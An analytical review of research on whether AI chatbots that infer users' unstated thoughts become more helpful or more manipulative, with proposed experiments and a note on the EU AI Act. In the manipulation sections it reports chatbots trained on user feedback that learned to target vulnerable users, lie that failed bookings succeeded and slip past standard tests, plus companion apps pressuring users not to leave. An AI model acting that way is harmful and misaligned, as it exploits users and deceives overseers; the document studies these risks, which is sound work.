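Users leave a lot out of their messages, so a model that infers what is missing should give better answers. For example, a chatbot that infers that a user asking for a packing list is afraid of forgetting their pills can put the pills first and skip the sightseeing tips.

Inferring what a user hasn't said makes a model more helpful only if the missing information matters to the answer, the model infers it correctly and can use it, and the answer improves enough to make a difference to the user. The tests on ThoughtTrace showed how often models infer incorrectly. In AttuneBench, models that identified moods accurately were not reliably better at predicting which reply a user wanted. Most of the evidence on whether accuracy helps comes from studies of couples, with some from experiments on ThoughtTrace and from assistants that build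 a model of their user.

### Accuracy and support in couples

In 2017, Sened and colleagues combined 21 studies, with 2,739 participants, in which romantic partners inferred each other's thoughts and feelings. Couples with more accurate partners were slightly more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.134. If accuracy and satisfaction both follow a bell curve, about 54% of the more accurate half of people would also be in the more satisfied half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.171 for negative emotions and a statistically insignificant 0.068 for positive ones.

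Accuracy may not cause even this small correlation, because people who are happy with their partner may pay more attention to them. The difference between positive and negative emotions is also uncertain. *Does Being Empathic Pay Off?* (Blanke, Rauers and Riediger, 2016) studied 208 women and found that skill with positive feelings was almost the only kind that predicted social adjustment. Negative emotions may also differ from one another. In *The distinct effects of empathic accuracy for appeasement and dominance emotions*, a study of people asking their partner to change, Le and colleagues (2020) expected accuracy to have different effects for emotions that appease the other person, such as embarrassment, and emotions that assert dominance, such as anger.

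Chatbot users mostly want help with a problem, so a study of how spouses help each other is more relevant than one of how satisfied they are. For *The Role of Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Spouses' Support Interactions*, Verhofstadt, Devoldre and colleagues (2016) filmed 45 couples in two ten-minute conversations. In each, one partner described a personal problem, such as stress at work, and the other responded. The researchers measured accuracy with Ickes's procedure, stopping the video every minute. Observers coded what the helper did in each speaking turn.

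| Type of support | Average share of the helper's turns | Change for each standard deviation of extra accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Practical, such as advice or a specific plan | 16% | +2.6 percentage points |
| Emotional, such as reassurance | 7% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Negative, such as criticism, from men | 9% | −2.4 percentage points |
| Negative, from women | 9% | +1.6 (not significant) |

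Verhofstadt and colleagues found that spouses who made more accurate inferences about their partners gave more practical help, which is also the kind of help chatbots mostly give. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 5 percentage points. The study tested dozens of associations in a small sample, so some of the significant ones may be due to chance, but earlier observational studies had also linked accuracy to practical help.

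Accuracy was unrelated to how much sympathy the helper felt during the conversation, with correlations of 0.00 for men and 0.02 for women. This matters because accuracy may only help when the helper cares. In *Is Empathic Accuracy Enough to Facilitate Responsive Behavior in Dyadic Interaction?*, Winczewski, Bowen and Collins (2016) had 91 couples discuss something stressful. When listeners felt concerned for their partner, the more accurate ones were more responsive. When they felt little concern, accuracy did not help and may have done harm. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Responsive Partners Show Two Kinds of Empathy*, Winczewski gives the example of someone who knows exactly how their partner feels about a fight with the boss, after hearing about it 17 times, but doesn't care.

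We can apply this finding without knowing whether a model can feel concern. A model's nearest equivalent to concern is probably what its developers trained and instructed it to do. A chatbot rewarded in training for long conversations may use the worry about the pills differently from one rewarded for solving the user's problem.

In the review by Hodges and colleagues, 13 of 14 papers linked accuracy to better treatment of others, but often only under some conditions, such as among men but not women. Five of the 14 papers measured lower aggression rather than actual help. Hodges and colleagues suspect that the causation often runs the other way, with helpful people trying harder to be accurate when they see a chance to help. Researchers usually judged the outcome themselves or had other outsiders judge it, and they hardly ever asked the targets whether they had felt understood or helped.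 Tests of chatbots can easily avoid this omission by asking the user.

### What users' real thoughts are worth

Jin and colleagues ran two experiments on how much a model gains from knowing what users were thinking. In the first, three models predicted each user's next message, either from the conversation alone or from the conversation and the user's private notes. An LLM judge scored how close each prediction was in meaning to the actual message, from 0 to 100.

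| Model | Conversation only | With the user's notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 | 35.5 |
| Average | 21.6 | 30.6 |

The notes clearly helped, but the predictions were still poor. On this scale, 25 means a vague or incidental connection to the real message and 50 means a partial match. Jin and colleagues used only notes that an LLM judge had rated at least 4 out of 5 for how informative they were, so a typical note would probably help less.

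One user asked what to do in Paris and got an itinerary of about 1,500 words. Given only the conversation, GPT-5.4 and Gemini predicted that the user would supply details such as interests or travel dates, and Claude predicted a question about how long to stay. But the user had privately noted that the answer was overwhelming and should be narrowed down. When also given that note, all three models predicted a request for a shorter list, and the user did ask for the top three things to do.

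Another user, who was learning the piano, wrote in a note that an answer had too many bullet points. This note made all three models' predictions worse, because the user never mentioned the formatting to the chatbot and went back to asking about classical music and jazz. But a chatbot that knew about the complaint could have switched to paragraphs. Predicting the next message is therefore an imperfect test of helpfulness, since information that worsens the prediction can still improve the answer.

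The second experiment used the notes for training. Jin and colleagues collected answers that had dissatisfied users and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them. They gave GPT-5.4 the user's private reaction for one set of rewrites and only the user's next message for another. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to prefer the rewrites to the original answers, and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, with GPT-4o judging the answers. The win rates below are adjusted for style, to reduce the effect of how an answer is presented.

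| Training data | Number of rewrites | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22.5% |
| Messages from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 41.5% |
| Messages from ThoughtTrace | 450 | 43.6% |
| Private reactions from ThoughtTrace | 1,000 | 48.1% |

The full gain was 25.6 percentage points, but 21.1 of those came from ThoughtTrace messages alone. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to imitate GPT-5.4, a far stronger model that could probably have improved many of the answers without user feedback. A useful control would have GPT-5.4 rewrite the same answers without seeing the reactions or the messages.

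Private reactions added another 4.5 points, but they also supplied more than twice as many rewrites as the messages did. Jin and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because both sets came from the same conversations, and users complain more in private than in their messages. They are right that this is an advantage of collecting private reactions, but the experiment can't show whether a private reaction is a better guide to rewriting an answer than a message is. Comparing 450 rewrites of each type would help answer that. Arena-Hard measures how well a model follows instructions in general, so the result also doesn't show that the dissatisfied users would have liked the new answers.

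Both experiments used what users had written, while a chatbot in use has only its own guesses. A user's note can contain facts that appear nowhere in the conversation, such as the fear of forgetting the pills. A model can base its guess only on the conversation and what it has learned about people in general, so the guess may add little information that wasn't already available to it. In CAREBench, for example, storytellers' real explanations helped the models, but the models' own explanations made most of them worse at naming emotions.

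Researchers could test this on the published ThoughtTrace data by adding two conditions to the prediction experiment. The models would receive their own guesses about the user's thoughts in one condition, and notes by a different user who had made a similar request in the other. If their own guesses helped no more than the other user's notes, the models would probably be gaining little from inferring what was particular to each user.

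### Assistants that model the user

A few research teams have built assistants that explicitly track what a user knows and wants. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired a coding assistant with a second model used only for understanding the user. The second model stores past sessions, summarises what the user wanted in each, and combines the summaries into a profile of the user's habits and preferences. When an instruction is vague, the assistant can query the second model about what the user probably means.

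The researchers tested the assistant on 500 real software problems, but replaced the detailed problem descriptions with vague requests from users played by GPT-5. GPT-5 had the details and could reveal them if the assistant asked. Some of the simulated users had little patience and would answer only one question at a time. Understanding the user could therefore help the assistant get the information it needed.

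With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model, the assistant with a partner solved 63.4% of the problems, compared with 51.9% for the ordinary assistant. In a second test, where users had individual preferences and a history of 20 earlier sessions, the gap was larger, at 59.7% to 18.1%. The simulated users also gave the assistant with a partner higher satisfaction scores, 3.62 out of 5 compared with 2.57.

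Some of the larger gap probably comes from memory rather than inference. The researchers built the partner to search the earlier sessions, while the ordinary assistant had no such help. They also had GPT-5 edit the users' messages in those sessions to fit each user's profile, which may have made the preferences easier to spot than in real conversations. Remembering a user's favourite software library makes an assistant more helpful, but doesn't require it to infer anything the user left unsaid.

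Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system in their own work for three weeks. The developers fully or partly accepted 86% of its 174 suggestions about what they wanted. This is the most realistic evidence that modelling users helps with practical tasks, but the study had no comparison group. One of the suggestions was to add tests for a new function, which many developers would accept from an assistant that knew nothing about them. Offering each developer some suggestions based on a colleague's profile would show how much of the 86% depends on knowing the individual.

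Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, have a model reconstruct what a user has seen, believes and intends. They present this as a foundation for better assistants, but their evidence comes from theory-of-mind tasks and doesn't show whether assistants become more helpful. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) tested such methods in interactions with users and found that the gains were often too small for users to notice, so a higher benchmark score did not give them a meaningfully better experience. Users can benefit without noticing, for example when a reminder stops them from forgetting something, so researchers should measure task outcomes as well as users' opinions of the assistant.

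A direct test would randomly assign users to chatbots that differ only in the information they use about the user's thoughts. One chatbot would answer normally, another would use its own inferences, a third would use inferences about a different user, and a fourth would use the user's real notes on their thoughts. Results from the fourth would show how much perfect accuracy could help, and results from the second would show how much of that benefit today's models can achieve.

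### Feeling understood

Chatbots can also help by making people feel understood, which may not require accurate inference. In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people felt more heard after receiving a message from an AI than one from an untrained person. The AI was also better at detecting emotions, according to USC Marshall, the researchers' business school, so accuracy may have contributed. But the AI messages also differed in other ways, such as offering fewer practical suggestions.

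People felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) reports that when messages were accurately labeled as coming from AI or a human, people felt equally heard by both. The AI's better writing seems to have roughly offset the effect of knowing that the message came from AI.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI in nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. Participants rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive. The label cannot have changed how accurately a reply captured what the participant felt, so people can feel more or less understood without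 any change in accuracy. People's choices can also differ from their ratings, as the title of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) indicates.

The template study by Gueorguieva and colleagues suggests how a model can seem understanding without inferring much. The researchers identified ten tactics for expressing empathy, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings and giving advice. In their first study, three models and people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts seeking support. Independent raters gave the models' replies average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human replies.

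Most of the models' replies started by paraphrasing the post and validating the writer's feelings, then gave advice or information, while people's replies were more varied. A longer version of the models' template matched 83% to 90% of their replies, and 60% to 83% in a separate sample. In the replies it matched, the template covered 81% to 92% of the text.

A templated reply can still be accurate if the model fills it with details that are right for the user. But paraphrasing repeats what someone has already said, and validation such as "anyone would feel that way" fits almost everyone, so neither requires much inference about unstated feelings. GPT-4 Turbo asked a question in only 6% of its replies, Llama 3.1 in 11% and Qwen 2.5 in 1%. These models mostly relied on what was in the post, although asking might have revealed what the writer had left out. The raters also hadn't written the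 posts themselves, so their scores don't measure whether the writers would have felt understood.

### Measuring accuracy and felt understanding together

Riehm (2026), in *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, proposes measuring both how understood a person feels and how accurately they are understood in the same interaction. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that turned users' words into a therapist's questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, later reported that people treated it as though it understood them. Riehm argues that someone in a romantic relationship can similarly feel deeply understood for months by a partner who has never grasped who they are.

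Riehm proposes a version of Ickes's procedure in which the target also rates how well understood they feel. A target who feels much better understood than the other person's accuracy scores justify has what Riehm calls a surplus of felt understanding. Riehm predicts that this surplus will persist if the other person rarely says anything specific enough about the target to be wrong, or keeps repeating a claim that the target has corrected.

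For the packing-list user, "you seem worried about forgetting your medication" is a more useful test than "travel can be stressful" because it is specific enough to be right or wrong. How the chatbot handles a correction is just as informative. If the user says they aren't afraid of flying, and the chatbot apologises but reassures them about the flight again the next week, it hasn't retained the correction. A benchmark for assistants with memory could test this by including corrections in early conversations and checking whether they affect later ones.

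No data support the proposal yet, and Riehm developed it mainly for couples. Chatbots may be easier to test, because researchers can ask the model for an inference after each message without the user seeing it. This also captures inferences that the chatbot may leave out of its replies. For example, if it puts medication at the top of the list without comment, the user may not realise that it inferred their worry.

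Measuring both accuracy and how understood users feel would show whether developers can use one as a substitute for the other. Suppose chatbot A scores 20% for accuracy and 6 out of 7 for felt understanding, while chatbot B scores 30% and 5 out of 7. A company that looks only at users' ratings would choose A, although B infers users' feelings and intentions more accurately. Neither score shows which chatbot is more helpful, so the benchmark should also record whether users got what they needed.

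### When an inference is wrong or unwelcome

Wrong inferences matter mainly when someone acts on them. Hodges and colleagues give the example of an uncle who buys expensive opera tickets for a relative who has already told him they hate opera, which may make him seem generous but not empathic. Hodges and colleagues also suspect that people get much less credit for noticing someone is upset if they misread the reason.

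A chatbot can make an answer worse by responding to a complaint the user never had. GPT-5.4 wrongly inferred that the ThoughtTrace user without a microwave was partly dissatisfied. If a chatbot had acted on that inference by apologising and giving a much shorter answer, it would have removed the detail the user liked.

How confident a model should be before it acts depends on what it stands to gain or lose. If a correct inference brings a benefit and a wrong one has a cost, acting is worthwhile when:

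chance of being right > cost ÷ (benefit + cost)

A model can be sure enough that a user is worried to act on it, but not sure enough to mention it. Suppose putting medication on the packing list gains 1 point if the user is worried about it and loses 0.1 points if they aren't. The model should add it if there is at least a 9% chance that the user is worried (0.1 ÷ 1.1). Telling the user "I can tell you're anxious" might gain only 0.5 points if true and lose 1 point if false, so the model should be at least 67% sure before saying it (1 ÷ 1.5).

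Even a correct inference can be unwelcome. People may keep a thought to themselves because they are embarrassed or not yet sure what they feel. Hodges and colleagues suspect that visible efforts to read someone's mind can seem odd or threatening, though they know of no research on this. A user who has never mentioned their health might well be disturbed if a chatbot tells them, correctly, that they seem worried about their pills.

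In relationships, accuracy can also hurt the perceiver. *Love Lost in Translation* cites evidence that couples become less close and less stable when one partner correctly infers thoughts that threaten the relationship, such as attraction to someone else. A chatbot has no such relationship to lose, so most of the harm falls on its users, especially when it tells them what it has inferred about somebody else. If a user pastes in their partner's messages and asks what the partner really feels, an accurate answer could expose something the partner chose not to say, and a wrong one could start an argument over a feeling the partner never had.

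Acting on an inference without mentioning it avoids some embarrassment but makes mistakes harder to correct. A user who reads "you seem nervous about flying" can reply that they aren't. If the chatbot silently leaves out flights because it thinks the user is nervous, the user may never learn why the options are limited. A chatbot should therefore say when an inference has led it to leave something out, or ask first. It usually doesn't need to explain when it only adds something harmless, such as medication on a packing list.

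## Whether more accurate inference makes a model better at manipulation

A chatbot that correctly infers that a user is scared of forgetting their pills could use that fear to sell them travel insurance they don't need. Models can already change people's opinions and get them to give money away, but mostly by supplying a lot of information, which takes little insight into the individual. It is uncertain whether more accurate inference would make models much more persuasive, and the most direct evidence that it might comes from only 41 rounds of a persuasion game.

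### From a worry to a sale

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. That definition of manipulation is too narrow for a study of empathic accuracy, because a chatbot can exploit a fear without saying anything false. For example, a chatbot selling insurance could say "Imagine being alone in Lisbon without your medication" to frighten the user into buying, instead of explaining what the policy covers. Manipulation should therefore also include exploiting a fear, a need or a gap in someone's knowledge to get them to make a choice they would reject if they understood what was happening.

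The same inference can serve either purpose. If the policy is good value and pays for replacement medication, mentioning the pills is useful advice.

Better inference makes manipulation more effective only if the chatbot infers a vulnerability correctly, finds a message that exploits it and works better than the usual sales pitch, and gets the user to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done. The second condition may fail when the vulnerability is common. Many travellers worry about losing something important, so a chatbot that mentions lost luggage to everyone may sell nearly as many policies as one that infers each user's worries. Hodges and colleagues give a similar example of a saleswoman who has learned that house buyers who work at the university always ask about schools. She is using normative accuracy, or knowledge of what is typical of a group, and may not need to infer what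 each buyer is thinking.

### People who use accuracy against others

People can use accurate inferences about others to harm them. A gaslighter, for example, has to know what the victim believes in order to make them doubt it. There is little research on this, partly because experiments that let people harm each other raise ethical problems. Only one paper in the review by Hodges and colleagues linked greater accuracy to worse treatment of others, which took the form of more blaming.

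Studies of abusive relationships, however, mostly suggest that abusers are not usually good at reading their victims. Clements and colleagues (2007) compared couples in violent and nonviolent relationships and found that violent men were less accurate about their partners' thoughts and feelings, as were the abusive men in the study that Ickes described to Bye. These findings are weaker evidence about manipulation, because a man who controls his partner through threats has little need to know what she is thinking.

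Research on negotiation supports the worry slightly more. In experiments by Galinsky and colleagues (2008), negotiators got better results for themselves and for both sides combined when told to consider what the other side was thinking. Considering the other side's feelings helped less and sometimes made results worse. But the researchers didn't check the negotiators' inferences against the other side's self-reports, and Eyal and colleagues later found that imagining someone's perspective does not reliably make people more accurate about what that person thinks or feels. The negotiators may have done better for another reason, such as asking more questions.

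### Arguments that work on most people

The strongest evidence of how persuasive models are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Models and people tried to change the views of thousands of participants on British policy issues in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The models moved opinion by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers. The 56 debaters included four world champions.

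The models' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Models limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Across groups of people and models, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

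Listening to the other person apparently gave human persuaders no advantage. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts. The persuaders chose their own strategies and described them afterwards, so this isn't a proper test of whether listening helps. But the models' advantage also held in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants the researchers examined, as one would expect if the models' arguments work on most people.

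A model can also deceive people without knowing much about them. Participants in the Hackenburg study suspected a partner of making things up nearly as often when its claims were accurate as when they were inaccurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

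Facts also matter when the aim is to correct a false belief. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several changes to conversations in which an AI argues against a conspiracy theory. Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the AI's effect.

Some emotional appeals need hardly any inference either. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) audited six apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. A GPT model played the users and, after four replies from the chatbot, said goodbye with a stock phrase such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses from each app. The manipulative tactics included hinting at a reward for staying, implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions and ignoring the goodbye. A chatbot can use all of these once it recognises a farewell, without inferring how the user feels or why they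 are leaving.

### Messages tailored to the person

If reading individuals made a big difference, personal information should make models much more persuasive. The results are mixed, but the gains look small.

Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, its advantage over people was not statistically significant. This does not prove that the facts helped, because the difference between the two results may be due to chance. Comparing GPT-4 with the facts directly against GPT-4 without them would be a better test.

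*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by many of the researchers who later tested the debaters, made such comparisons on a much larger scale, with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models. It tried three kinds of tailoring:

- giving the model the participant's initial opinion and their written explanation of it
- training the model on conversations that came with this information and nine facts about the participant, such as age and party
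- training a second model on the same information to pick the most persuasive reply for that participant

Tailoring messages helped, but much less than using a larger model or training one specifically to persuade. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found no evidence that targeted messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one.

Most of this tailoring used facts such as age and party, which indicate what people in a group tend to think, so it was closer to stereotyping than to distinctive accuracy. The written explanations are more informative because people stated their own reasons for opposing a policy, and the model didn't have to infer them. Even then, the gain was small. This is fairly good evidence that more accurate inference would add little to political persuasion. It may not apply to selling things or to emotional pressure, where knowing someone's private fear could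 matter more than knowing why they support a tax.

### A game that rewards knowing what the other player wants

In most persuasion studies, a model can succeed with good general arguments. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game designed to prevent this. A persuader wants a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things the target may like, dislike or not care about, such as the speed of AI development. The target knows only five of the nine effects. The persuader knows all nine and can reveal any of them, but can't lie.

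Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, and the target currently prefers C. Telling the target one good thing about A and one bad thing about C may be enough to persuade them. But if the target learns everything, they will choose a third proposal, B. The persuader therefore has to work out which facts will appeal to this target and keep quiet about the rest.

The persuader could see the target's preferences and knowledge in half the games and had to ask or guess in the other half. The target was a simple bot that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games when it could see this information and did no better than chance when it couldn't.

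In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3 and added human targets. The table shows how often the persuader won. A persuader that revealed facts at random would win about 7.5% of games against the bot.

| Target | o3, preferences hidden | o3, preferences shown | People, preferences hidden | People, preferences shown |
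|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 needed to know the target's preferences and was bad at finding them out. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. Against people, it did well even without knowing their preferences, and it asked less than one question per game on average. Many of its winning conversations would have failed against the bot. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades people by other means, such as giving them a lot of information.

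The bottom row comes closest to testing whether accuracy makes a model more persuasive. When o3 could see how targets had answered a survey about their preferences, it won 17 of 18 games, compared with 10 of 23 when it couldn't. If that difference is real, a model that could infer those preferences would be far more persuasive than o3 was without the survey answers. But the researchers excluded more than half of the games, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their survey answers. When they relaxed this rule, the difference was no longer statistically significant. With assigned preferences, the increase from 51% to 66% was not significant either.

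Winning the game also didn't necessarily harm the target. Some games had an option that was better for both players than the target's first choice, and people with assigned preferences almost never ended up with an option worse than the one the bot would have picked from the same facts. A test of manipulation needs a choice that benefits the persuader at the target's expense. It should use newer models, since o3 dates from April 2025 and the best models of late 2026 may be much better at asking questions.

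### Training that rewards exploiting users

A model can learn to single out vulnerable users without being told to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most users approved of sound advice, but some approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

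Even when only 2% of users were of the second kind, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This is the clearest example of a model combining the first two steps, which are picking out a vulnerable person and choosing a message that exploits the vulnerability.

Identifying the vulnerable users was easy, though, because each conversation began with a description of the user, which implied that the vulnerable ones were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The effect also appeared with descriptions that did not mention gullibility, so the model apparently needed only some clue that distinguished the two groups. Spotting such a clue is much easier than inferring an unstated worry from a request for a packing list. A more accurate model might find vulnerable users from subtler clues, but Williams and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy.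 The users were also language models, so the experiment can't show how real people would respond.

More worryingly, adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. In another scenario, a chatbot learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

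Standard tests also missed the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of flattery and toxic language. A developer who checks how a chatbot treats the average user would see nothing wrong. A better test is to give the chatbot pairs of conversations that are identical except for signs that one user is lonely, dependent or frightened, and compare the advice.

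### Changing what people do

People don't always act on a changed opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. They therefore ran a separate test in which participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either a model or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the model raised donations by 21 pence on average and the fundraisers by 7 pence. The model was told to explain what donations achieve, so this was persuasion rather than manipulation, and it didn't depend on guessing anyone's private feelings.

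The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new decision to donate. But a brief effect is enough for a salesperson, because the user only has to buy the insurance once.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing manipulation itself. In its experiment, 233 people made financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict, while talking to a randomly assigned chatbot. Chatbots with a hidden, self-serving goal moved more people towards harmful options than a neutral chatbot did. Also giving such a chatbot a set of psychological tactics added little to this effect.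 The experiment does not show whether a chatbot with a self-serving goal does more harm when it understands the user better.

Covert influence can also be weak. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Over eight weeks, it shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly shifted it by 21 points. The stealth effect was probably small because people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. They do bring up their worries, which would give a manipulative chatbot more opportunities. The stealth chatbot also used what it knew about participants only to decide which side to argue, so the experiment didn't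 test whether exploiting a personal vulnerability would have worked better.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. If models were changing votes on a large scale, somebody would probably have noticed by now. But a chatbot that sells slightly too much insurance to anxious travellers might go unnoticed, and only the company that runs it would have the data.

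### An experiment to isolate the effect

Comparing strong models with weak ones can't show whether more accurate inference makes manipulation more effective, because strong models also know more facts and write better. Researchers need to keep the model the same and change only what it knows about the user. The randomised trial of helpfulness, in which chatbots had different information about the user's thoughts, could test this if half of the chatbots had a self-serving goal.

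Suppose participants plan a trip with $20 of the researchers' money and keep whatever they don't spend. They first write down privately what worries them about travelling. A chatbot then helps them plan, and they can buy one of two insurance policies or none. The researchers instruct some chatbots to recommend whatever suits the participant and others to sell the more expensive policy, which is worse value for everyone in the experiment. Within each group, the four conditions are much the same as in the trial of helpfulness: the chatbot receives the participant's report, its own inference, another participant's report or nothing. The other participant's report is the false state, which lets researchers measure how much of any effect comes from having a plausible worry to talk about. All chatbots should have the same facts about the policies and the same word limit, because the amount of information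 strongly affects persuasion.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What the chatbot receives | Self-serving goal: buy the worse policy | Helpful goal: make the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 50% |
| Another participant's report | 31% | 50% |
| Its own inference | 33% | 56% |
| The participant's own report | 42% | 62% |

In this example, knowing the participant's real worries rather than someone else's raises sales of the worse policy by 11 percentage points. The model's own inference raises them by only 2 points, less than a fifth as much. With the helpful goal, its inference achieves half the gain that knowing the real worries does (6 of 12 points). Today's inferences would then do more to help users than to exploit them, but a more accurate model could do more of both. If sales in the self-serving column didn't rise with accuracy, developers could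 improve accuracy without worrying much about this kind of manipulation.

A purchase alone doesn't show that someone was manipulated, because people can choose a poor policy for their own reasons. So a week after the purchase, the researchers should reveal the chatbot's instructions and what each policy covers, ask participants whether they regret their choice, and offer a full refund. Refund requests are a useful check because some people will be too embarrassed to admit regret. The helpful group provides a baseline, since people regret some good decisions too.

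To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, a study needs about 350 people per group, or 2,800 across all eight groups. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 per group, or 11,000 in total. The smaller study is feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 7,000 participants.

Participants would have to agree beforehand to talk to a chatbot that might act against their interests. This could make them warier than ordinary users, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect. It should still detect differences between the groups, because everyone would get the same warning.

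### Disclosure, consent and storage

If manipulation depends on people not knowing what a chatbot is doing, telling them should weaken it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 British policy issues on which AI had been especially persuasive. Before the conversation, some participants saw a card disclosing the chatbot's intention to persuade them and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 issues, while a plain label had little effect.

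In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. One possible reason is that people learn less from a general warning than from the actual instructions. Another is that good evidence against a conspiracy theory is still good evidence when readers know why the AI is presenting it, whereas a one-sided case for a policy becomes less persuasive. Disclosure would be an ideal safeguard if it weakened bad arguments more than good ones, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that it does.

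A chatbot that infers feelings should disclose what it inferred and what it is using the inference for. The packing-list user could judge the advice for themselves if told, "We suggested this policy because you seem worried about your medication, and we earn a commission." Consent should be equally specific, because a user who lets a chatbot adjust its tone to their mood has not agreed to let it use their mood to sell them something.

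Companies should also limit how long they keep inferences. An inference that a user is nervous today is little use for next month's packing list, but a year's record of everything that made them nervous would be very useful to someone who wants to exploit them. The simplest rule is to delete inferred feelings when the conversation ends unless the user asks the chatbot to remember them. Users should be able to see and correct whatever remains. It would also help to keep these records away from systems that choose advertisements or try to prolong conversations, since the training experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for pleasing users can be enough to make it manipulative.

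None of these measures changes the chatbot's goal, which may matter more than its accuracy. Costello and colleagues' result suggests also instructing the chatbot to say only true things, although it could still choose the most frightening ones.

### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for emotion recognition, but they don't apply to most chatbots. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which describes physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics such as a face or a voice. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, this definition covers inferring emotions from the way someone types, but not from the content of written text.

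Under the Act, a chatbot is therefore an emotion recognition system if it infers anxiety from a trembling voice, but not if it infers anxiety from the words "I'm convinced I'll forget my pills". The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, covers only the chatbot that uses the voice, as does the duty to tell people that they are exposed to such a system. This makes little sense as a way to protect people's private feelings, because people learn more about what others feel from words than from faces. A company could infer from an employee's chat messages that they are unhappy without breaking this particular ban.

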